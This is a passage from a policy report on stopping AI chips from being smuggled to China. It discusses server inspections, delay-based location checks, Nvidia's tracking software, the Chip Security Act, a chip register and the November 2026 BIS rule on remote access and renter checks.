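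The calculation also assumes that the test always recognizes a dummy. If a test catches only half of them, the inspector needs 119 tests, not 59, to find a 5% share. If the test relies on reading labels that the smuggler has replaced, the inspector could read all 2,107 and find no dummies.

Even if all 59 tests are reliable, a buyer that had sold 1% of its servers would have about a 55% chance of passing. The seller has to decide how many missing servers it is willing to overlook and choose the sample size accordingly.

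### A sound inspection

The inspector should start with a list from the manufacturer, not the buyer. The list should give the serial number of every server delivered and the identity of every chip inside it. The manufacturer therefore has to record which chips it put in which server, and keep that record where its sales staff can't change it.

**Short notice** makes staging harder. Sun's alleged plan needed about 100 people, and a buyer would struggle to assemble them and 2,000 convincing copies overnight. The sales contract or export license should therefore give the inspector access within a day or two. A US official usually needs the host government's cooperation, which can add delay. If the buyer has several warehouses, inspectors should visit them all on the same day so that nobody can move the same servers between them.

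Next, **the inspector chooses which units to check**. The inspector numbers every unit on the manufacturer's list, draws a sample with a random number generator and asks to see those units. This catches both dummies and missing servers. If the host says a chosen unit is under repair or at the bottom of a stack, the inspector should go to the repair shop or wait for the unit, because accepting a substitute would let the host choose the sample.

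The inspector should power on the chosen servers, which immediately exposes any empty case. The inspector should also run a short calculation on every chip, since a smuggler could remove the eight valuable chips from a real server and leave the rest. Many warehouses won't have a suitable power supply, so the inspector can have the servers taken to a data hall and should stay with them on the way.

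If each server takes half an hour to unpack and test, 59 servers would take about 30 hours, or two days for two inspectors. That is little work to protect an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Servers that are already running take far less time to inspect, because the inspector can query all of them over the data center's internal network and then physically check a few.

**Device attestation** identifies the chips inside a server. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the laptop checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A sticker or a recording of an earlier inspection can't produce that signature. But a dummy server could contain a small radio or cable link that passes the number to the real server in China and returns the signature. To prevent this, the inspector should disconnect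 the server from every outside network, look inside the case and connect the laptop directly.

**Independent pay** matters because every other step depends on an honest inspector. Neither the buyer nor a salesperson who earns a commission on the order should pay the inspector's fee, hotel or entertainment. Sending two people from different organizations would make it harder to recruit a friendly auditor, and would have made it harder for one person to skip the visit. The report should go straight to someone with the authority to stop shipments.

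Hiring an outside inspector isn't enough either. Covering Katy News reports that prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper accuse Benlin Yuan of helping recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and telling them to hide that the chips were going to China. If the allegation is true, those inspectors worked for the smugglers, and a report from them would have been no more reliable than the smugglers' own claims.

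The inspector should also check who the hosts are. Calling Company-1's law firm on an independently found number could have established whether it employed a "Michael".

### Inspecting by video

An inspector can check equipment remotely by watching a live video feed and telling a person at the site where to point the camera. Avellar thinks this takes fewer resources than sending someone abroad but is easier to stage or manipulate, for instance with AI-generated video. Avellar would save physical inspections for high-risk exports because they take so much labor and money.

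The August 2025 audit is a good example of how not to inspect equipment. If Sun supplied the pictures while the auditor was elsewhere, the audit was in effect a video inspection in which Sun chose what to film. It would have had the weaknesses of a remote check as well as the cost of sending an auditor abroad.

A live inspection directed by the auditor would be considerably better. The auditor could ask for continuous video of the walk from the street to the server hall, then choose a server from the manufacturer's list and have someone open it, write a random word on the case and switch it on. An ordinary dummy would fail, but someone with a good system for faking video might still pass if they could respond to unexpected requests in real time.

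| | On-site inspection | Live video directed by the auditor | Photos or video from the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the units | Inspector | Auditor, if the camera operator follows instructions | Buyer |
| Powering on | Inspector can do it | Auditor can watch | Buyer can film another server |
| Device attestation | Inspector can disconnect the network | Buyer could pass the request to a server elsewhere | Buyer could pass the request to a server elsewhere |
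| Main weakness | A dishonest or careless inspector | Staging or synthetic video | The buyer controls everything |
| Sensible use | Large or suspicious orders | Frequent checks between visits | Arranging a visit |

Device attestation by video shows that a real chip responded, but not that the chip is in the room, because the auditor can't tell whether the cable in the video leads to the server or to a link with China. Measuring how long the chip takes to respond can help locate it. Avellar suggests doing this continuously and following up with a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

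### Accredited export auditors

BIS could also have private firms do the inspections. Under Grunewald's proposal, importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve the auditor's plan, and the auditor would report any evidence of diversion to BIS. Candidates include the big accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, and new specialist firms. BIS could make an audit a condition of a license, or exempt buyers who use an approved auditor from needing a license.

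In the basic method, an auditor would make a random visit to a data center, count the servers, and inspect a few at random. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number of end-use checks BIS now does across all controlled goods.

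Grunewald puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, about 0.005% of their purchase price. At 840 inspections a year, that is roughly $3,000 each, which seems low for a trip abroad and a day or two of testing, although local inspectors would be cheaper. But even at $30,000 per inspection, the annual cost would be only 0.05% of the purchase price.

Grunewald estimates that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 staff to run it, but describes these figures as highly uncertain. BIS already does similar work for its Validated End-User program, in which it vets foreign companies in advance, reviews their reports and coordinates site visits. BIS could probably expand its oversight of auditors more easily than its own network of officers abroad.

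The conflict of interest is harder to solve. An importer that hires its own auditor will prefer one that finds nothing, and an auditor that reports diversion will lose the client. Accreditation helps, because BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. But a lenient auditor could follow every step of the plan and still announce each visit a week early. Manufacturers that audit their own customers have an additional conflict, because they profit from the next order. The friendly auditor in the Super Micro case was allegedly one of the manufacturer's employees.

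BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a fund that all importers pay into. Auditors would then earn the same amount whatever they found, and importers couldn't replace them. BIS should also repeat some inspections without telling the auditors which ones. Repeating 5% would take 42 visits a year for every million chips. If an auditor falsified 20 reports in a year, BIS would have about a 64% chance of rechecking at least one. BIS would need enough officers, or a separate group of auditors, to make those visits.

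Visiting large sites more often also gives smugglers an opportunity at small ones. Suppose auditors chose each site to inspect at random, with probability proportional to its number of chips. Over six months, a site with 7,000 of the million chips would have about a 95% chance of at least one visit, but a site with 500 would have a 19% chance. A smuggler could respond by spreading its purchases across many small data centers. Auditors should therefore treat sites with the same owner, landlord or source of money as one large site, and set a minimum number of visits for the rest.

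## Checking where chips are after the sale

A buyer can dismantle and move servers after an inspector has confirmed where they are. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a company that sells location-checking technology, cites a news report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips this way. Server makers had reportedly inspected the chips in data centers abroad before someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. More frequent visits would catch this sooner, but they are expensive. A seller or regulator can instead check the chips remotely every day, as long as they have power and a network connection.

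### How a delay-based check works

A delay-based check uses the same device attestation as an on-site inspection, but over the internet and with a clock running:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and replies. The server stops its clock and checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer keeps on record.
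3. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

A computer next to the server can't answer for the chip unless it has the chip's key. Without the key, it would have to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the reply, which takes as long as if the chip had answered directly.

The reply has to make a round trip, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) × signal speed

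IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published Avellar's work, gives the speed of light in fiber-optic cable as about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a buyer says its servers are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a trusted server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 3 milliseconds:

(3 / 2) × 200 = 300 kilometers

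A smuggler might have a faster link than ordinary fiber, such as radio, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The chip could then be at most 450 kilometers away, whatever technology the smuggler used. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber and about 17 even in a vacuum, so the chip can't be in Hong Kong.

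The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,950 kilometers from Singapore. Slower replies therefore become less useful quite quickly:

| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 ms** | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fiber |
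| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Near a border, the server has to be close to the chip. Seoul is about 600 kilometers from Qingdao in China, so a server in Seoul needs a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Qingdao, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, it adds 200 kilometers to the distance limit for a signal in fiber. The verifier can subtract a standard allowance for signing, but only if a smuggler can't make the chip sign any faster.

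Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. GeoComply adds that the servers should also time each other, to expose any server that someone has moved or taken over. IAPS reports that recent methods have reached a median error below 10 kilometers with excellent server coverage, but most of that research did not consider someone trying to cheat. An operator can distort the location estimate by deliberately delaying replies, though it can't make the chip look closer to a server than it really is.

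### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a device with that key was within the calculated distance when it answered. The check exposes a relabeled server, but it does not show who owns the chip or what it is computing. A customer in Beijing could be using the chip remotely at that moment.

The proof depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, they could leave a cheap device with a copy of the key in Johor and send the chip to China. Each chip has its own key, so they would have to do this for every chip. At the Earthmade price, a chip and its share of the server cost about $35,000, and Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price, so extraction would have to cost less than about $35,000 per chip to be profitable.

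A software flaw that revealed the keys of a whole chip model would be much worse, because a smuggler could use it thousands of times for almost nothing. Theft of the key the manufacturer uses to certify its chips would also be much worse. The manufacturer should be able to cancel compromised keys. Inspectors should still visit some sites and run a calculation on the chips that a cheap device with a copied key would fail.

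### Slow replies and silent chips

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York through Stockholm and Munich travels 11,050 kilometers instead of 7,500. Congestion and equipment inside the data center add further delay. After experimenting with real response times, IAPS concluded that checks assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm the location of nearby chips more than half the time.

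Repeating the check helps with congestion, because only the fastest reply matters. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of failing, ten attempts would all fail about 0.1% of the time. But if the data center's traffic always takes a long detour, every attempt will fail. The verifier then needs a server closer to the data center or on a better-connected network.

A slow reply is therefore not evidence that a chip is in China. A chip in Johor with a bad connection and a chip in Shenzhen could both take 40 milliseconds to answer. The verifier should treat the location as unconfirmed and ask why the reply was slow. IAPS suggests that a sudden change from a chip's usual response time could mean someone has moved it, although a change in the network could have the same effect.

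Chips that are switched off can't reply to a location check. Avellar warns that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went on to China after delivery in Southeast Asia, and they might never have answered a challenge while at the declared site. The sales contract should therefore set a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 30 days after delivery. If the data hall isn't ready by then, the buyer can ask for more time and let someone inspect the boxes.

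After installation, a daily check is reasonable because an automated check takes little effort to repeat. With monthly checks, a smuggler could have four weeks before the verifier noticed a missing chip. Repairs and power cuts will stop some legitimately used chips from responding, so the verifier might ask for an explanation after three days without a response and an inspection after a week. It should act sooner if hundreds of chips at one site stop responding at the same time.

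Even a daily check sends an alert only after someone has unplugged the servers. It's most useful when the buyer still wants something from the seller. Company-1 placed its orders over two years, so if the allegations are right, an alert about the first missing batch could have stopped later shipments.

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

More familiar ways of locating a device are more precise, but they are also easier to fake. The figures below are from IAPS.

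| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3–100 meters | Poor reception in data centers; researchers built a device that fakes the signal for about $200 |
| Wi-Fi networks, cell towers and internet addresses | 50–500 meters in good conditions | A relay can make the chip appear elsewhere; one demonstration of faking a location cost less than $120 |
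| **Delay-based check** | 10–1,000 kilometers | Needs trusted servers nearby, and slow networks cause false alarms |

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the deception. A chip in a data center would be an easier target, since the operator controls everything around the chip and can take as long as it likes to fake the signals.

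An internet address mainly shows where traffic enters the public network. A smuggler could give a chip in China an apparent Malaysian address by routing its traffic through a computer in Malaysia. But the detour would lengthen the delay, so it wouldn't fool a delay-based check. Internet addresses are still worth recording because some smugglers will forget to hide their real ones.

### Nvidia's location software

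Public evidence from real AI chips is limited. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. The demonstration suggests that older chips can be checked this way, but it doesn't show how often the check would fail across thousands of chips in commercial data centers.

The largest practical effort is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. In December 2025, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built a feature to estimate which country a chip is in from communication delays. Nvidia described the software as a tool for monitoring chips' health and inventory.

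Nvidia says that for the identity check, the program collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration is intact, but not where the chip is.

Nvidia offers the software free, but its device attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It doesn't cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in several of the alleged smuggling cases.

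Use of the software was originally voluntary. As Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out, operators could simply decline it, so it was unlikely to stop much smuggling. Nvidia has since tightened its rules:

- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that computing providers there had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. It also reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.
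- On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will also inspect equipment at customers' sites. Nvidia did not disclose any penalties.

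The 100,000 chips are about as many as xAI's Colossus data center alone once housed. Nvidia also did not give a start date or say how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The method matters because if the customer types in the site's address, Nvidia has only the customer's word for where the chip is, even when the chip's identity is certain.

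Customers also install the program themselves. A customer that enrolls 900 of its 1,000 servers could pass every check while the other 100 are in China, so Nvidia has to compare the enrolled chips with its own sales records.

The checks should be cheap. IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, less than the price of four servers in the Earthmade order. Investigating failed checks could easily cost more.

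### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

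In early December, the last congressional leader whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the final defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century, so the Act will probably become law.

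The details below come from the version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he offered in June. Eastland's sources say the final negotiations changed the Act very little, but its wording could still differ. The June version allows Commerce to accept several kinds of mechanism:

| Mechanism | What it would rest on |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The auditor's observations |
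| Periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company or another entity Commerce considers reliable | The company's own word, including its certification that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips |
| **Delay-based checks** through a trusted server | Signed replies and measured times |
| Anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody diverted the chips | Depends on the mechanism |

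The Act would therefore not necessarily lead to location tracking. Commerce could require delay-based checks in Malaysia and accept signed statements from an American cloud company in Germany. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, given how long the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had to prepare.

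Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to put the requirement into effect. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

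The June version also weakened the requirement to report failed checks. Under the committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a check could not confirm that a chip was still outside restricted destinations. The June version changed "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include a reporting requirement". If Commerce leaves the requirement out, a seller could learn that a check had failed and not tell BIS.

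The Act leaves another gap because it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirements to chips inside the United States. A smuggler could buy chips from an American supplier, as Hao Global did, and export them without enrolling them in a location check. The export would still be illegal, but no trusted server would be checking where the chips were.

### Objections on security, privacy and sales

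The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make the chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. The risk is real, because a program that runs on every server in a data center and communicates with an outside service is an attractive target for hackers. But a location check only has to sign a random number, so it doesn't need permission to change anything. Nvidia's program can only read data, and outsiders can inspect its code.

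The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, changes to hardware or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It also doesn't explicitly forbid Commerce from requiring these measures under other powers.

A delay-based check needs very little private information, just the chip's key, the time and the result. IAPS says the check lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without intrusive monitoring. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the chips are and how much power they use. A cloud company could reasonably refuse to share a daily record of its business with its main supplier. Offering the location check as a separate program would answer most of this objection.

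The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, worries about lost sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes its warning that the features risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". PC Gamer reports that Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chips. Some foreign customers may distrust any American tracking, however limited.

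Tracking could also make some sales easier. IAPS argues that it would reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries, and the June text asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with tracking. A Malaysian data center that now needs a license might accept a daily check in return for a faster decision. If tracking puts American companies at a disadvantage, Commerce can waive the requirements under certain conditions after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

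The association also called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, but "untested" still seems fair until someone publishes error rates.

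### A register of chips and owners

A verifier checking locations can notice that a chip is missing only if it knows the chip exists. A register would list every chip's serial number, public key, owner and approved site. Phone networks use registers of serial numbers to block stolen phones, which need the network to make calls. A chip register couldn't block smuggled chips this way because they can work without contacting anyone.

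The register would still make several kinds of fraud harder. If a seller had delivered 1,000 chips and only 800 had ever replied, the register would show which 200 to look for. It would also reveal a buyer that presented the same chips to two auditors as separate orders. And it could help settle disputes such as the one over Megaspeed, where Epoch AI's estimate allowed for up to 50,000 missing chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. An outside auditor could test that claim with a register and dated replies from each chip.

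Under the June text, Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and may require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. Without one, each manufacturer would have only its own list, which could quickly become outdated as chips are resold.

No single organization could keep the whole register accurate:

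| Entry | Who should supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and public key | Chip manufacturer | Ask the chip to sign a challenge |
| Server that contains the chip | Server maker, then repair firms | Open a random sample |
| **Owner and end user** | Seller and buyer, separately | Ownership checks and contact with the end user |
| Location | Trusted servers | Inspect sites that fail the check and a random sample of the rest |
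| Sale, repair or disposal | Current owner | Confirmation from whoever receives the chip |

The owner's name would be the least reliable entry in the register. If the register accepted whatever name the buyer typed, it could list false owners, as company registers can. Each entry should therefore show who supplied it, when, and whether anyone checked it. An owner should also remain responsible for a chip until the next owner confirms receipt and passes the ownership checks.

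BIS has the legal authority to investigate false entries, but its technology is outdated. Nvidia has better data on its own chips, but it has a commercial interest in not finding its customers at fault, and the register would also have to include its competitors' chips. BIS could hire an independent operator, give its own investigators full access, and have auditors check a random sample of entries against the actual chips each year.

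## Checking who rents computing power

A data center in Johor could pass every location check and an unannounced inspection while a company in Shenzhen used all of the data center's chips over the internet. Someone has to look at the rental contracts to find out who is using the chips, and the operator may be the only party willing or able to show them.

Until recently, the operator might not have been breaking any rule. Exporters already needed a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but The National Law Review points out that BIS did not expressly say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rents. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. Some operators may never have recorded a renter's ultimate parent company,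 because they saw no legal reason to ask.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company from a restricted country. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS decides on applications case by case.

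Before it ships chips, the supplier must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, according to Holland & Knight. That includes whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a renter but appoints most of its directors, the data center should disclose this, even if the renter's largest shareholder is Singaporean.

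Some data centers will refuse to answer or won't know. Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both say that BIS will then presume that the supplier knows of a restricted use. National Law Review (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead describe the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve. On either reading, a supplier that gets no answer can't simply ship the chips, but the readings differ on how easily other evidence, such as an auditor's report, could allow the sale to go ahead.

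The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data center buys 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, the operator or owner needs its own license. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement. Data centers that served such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. After that date, a supplier should ask to see the license itself, since an application doesn't show that a license was granted.

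The rule covers indirect access. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 chips and passes them on to a Chinese company, that computing counts. Holland & Knight adds that the rule covers a renter with no Chinese owner that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, if the exporter has reason to know. The data center therefore has to ask its renters about their customers. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, is exempt if someone files a report with BIS. Checking that the computing is used only for this purpose requires evidence about what the chips run.

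The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS now appears to regulate a service as well as exports. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to change the law first.

### The new license destinations

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil comes from the same rule and applies regardless of who rents the chips. Commerce can add other countries. The exception for American buyers covers subsidiaries of American parent companies, but the exporter must file monthly reports. BIS eased its controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. A separate exception for that country covers transactions in which BIS has approved every party in advance.

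The American exception depends on ownership, and the data center's renters can come from anywhere. An American-owned data center in Johor can receive chips without the new Malaysian license, but its supplier still has to ask about Chinese renters. The monthly reports give BIS the parties' names and ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the quantity and TPP of the chips. They should help BIS track deliveries, but they don't list everyone who rents the chips.

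### How many chips reach 12 million TPP

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750. For the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

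The H100s would fill 95 servers, which would cost about $27 million at the Earthmade price and draw just under 1 megawatt. They would make up about 1% of a data center with the 8,900 servers from the earlier $2.5 billion example. An operator could break the rule using so little of its capacity that its overall revenue, power use and customer list would look normal.

Some planned projects are much larger. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* relays a New York Times report on A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. A Chinese technology company is expected to use it. At the Earthmade price, even $200 million would buy about 710 servers, more than seven times the threshold.

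The threshold is based on capacity and appears not to depend on how long the customer uses it. If so, renting 800 chips for one day would require a license, but renting 757 chips for a year would not. At 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed, those 757 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly 30 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

An operator also has to calculate the renter's share of the data center. BIS now says that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data center where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than 50% of the computing power. The two tests catch different customers:

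| H100s in the data center | Rented to a Chinese company | TPP rented | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50% of capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.9 million | No | **Yes** |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | **Yes** | No |

The National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that violated the older control to disclose their violations voluntarily. These companies' old rental records therefore matter as well as their current ones.

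### A customer split between sites or resellers

A renter can look smaller by splitting its order. The table shows what happens when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s, which total 15.8 million TPP.

| How it rents them | What each party sees | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One contract at one data center | Operator: 15.8 million | Over |
| 500 at each of two linked data centers | Each site's manager: 7.9 million | Over, because linked sites count together |
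| 500 from each of two resellers at one data center | Each reseller: 7.9 million. Operator: 15.8 million, if both resellers name their customer | Over |
| 500 at each of two unlinked data centers | Each operator: 7.9 million | Apparently under at both |

Data centers are linked if a physical or digital connection lets them work as a single pool of computing power. A chip seller that supplies only one of the linked sites could be told, accurately, that the site has 7.9 million TPP and see no reason to apply for a license. The seller needs to ask about all the linked sites, including those that buy from its competitors.

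Using two unlinked sites makes it harder for a renter to train one large model across both, because the sites would need to exchange a lot of data. The renter could still run separate jobs at each. It might also link the sites with its own software, possibly without either operator realizing it. An operator that sees heavy traffic between a renter's machines and another data center therefore has reason to ask the renter about it.

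It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it rents to unrelated Chinese customers. Summaries of the rule refer to computing for "a company" in some places and "companies" in others. A cautious operator renting 100 chips to each of ten such customers would count all 1,000 chips together.

Pooling operators' records would show how much computing power each customer rents in total. Every operator would report each large renter's ultimate parent, TPP, site and rental dates to one body, run by BIS or a contractor. In the last row of the table, this body would receive two reports of 7.9 million TPP and add them up. It would need a registration number for each ultimate parent, since two subsidiaries with different names would otherwise look like two customers. Resellers and operators would also have to identify the contract they were reporting, so that the body didn't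 count the same chips twice.

Reporting could start at 1 million TPP, or 64 H100s, to spare small customers. A company that wanted to rent 758 chips without appearing in the pool would then have to use at least 13 separate providers or false identities, which is possible but much more trouble than using two.

Under the rule, two unlinked data centers would still count separately, whatever their pooled total. However, National Law Review notes that BIS can require a license by notifying a party that particular items pose an unacceptable risk. Pooled records would help BIS decide whom to notify.

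### What an operator can find out

An operator should start with the same ownership checks that a chip seller makes on a buyer. It then has an advantage over the seller, because it deals with the customer every day and can compare what the customer declared with what the customer does.

| Question | Declaration | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Billing name and address | The account holder and country on incoming bank transfers |
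| Who uses the chips? | List of authorized users | Login records and requests for technical support |
| Does the renter pass capacity on? | Promise not to sublet | The renter's advertisements, or an attempt to rent from it under another name |
| Who receives the results? | Description of the project | The renter's contracts with its own customers |
| How much does it rent elsewhere? | Statement of other rentals | Pooled reports from other operators |

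Login records are easy to misread. A Chinese engineer may work for an American company, and a user in China can route traffic through Singapore to hide its origin. But disguising every login for a year is harder than filling in a false form once. If all the support requests for a customer that claims to be Indonesian come from a company in Shenzhen, the operator should ask who that company is.

If the operator finds a problem, it can also suspend the renter's access within minutes, whereas a seller that discovers a false end-use statement can't retrieve the chips.

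### Earlier attempts to identify renters

Partly because of this advantage, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government require computing providers to identify customers as banks do. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above a computing threshold, which the government would adjust as AI developed. The government never adopted the scheme as a whole, but several later rules used parts of it.

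In January 2024, BIS published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, collecting details such as names, addresses, payment sources and internet addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The draft relied on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the one behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Even if the draft rule had taken effect, it would not have covered a Singaporean company that rented out its own servers. The November 2026 rule can cover that company because its chips are subject to US export controls.

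BIS also tried vetting data centers itself. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a program, launched that October, which let operators receive chips without individual licenses after a "thorough" review. BIS could ask operators for detailed information about their customers, and the host government had to give assurances about security. The November 2026 rule abolished this program and the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

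Some customer checks remained in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025, BIS made it a red flag to supply a computing provider that trains models for companies headquartered in China, because of possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration also applied similar know-your-customer requirements to particular countries and deals. The new rule generally requires such checks but leaves most of them to the companies.

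### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company on Nvidia's block list, concerns both missing chips and undeclared users. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities have not disclosed any charges, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

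On its website, Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia partner that rents out AI servers. According to official filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company formed in October 2023, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. A basic check would have found an old company with a local owner and officers.

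A more curious seller could have found reasons to keep checking. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* notes that 7Road is also the name of a gaming company in Shenzhen. When the news agency AFP called the number on Megaspeed's website, the person who answered did not know the company and said it was a residential line.

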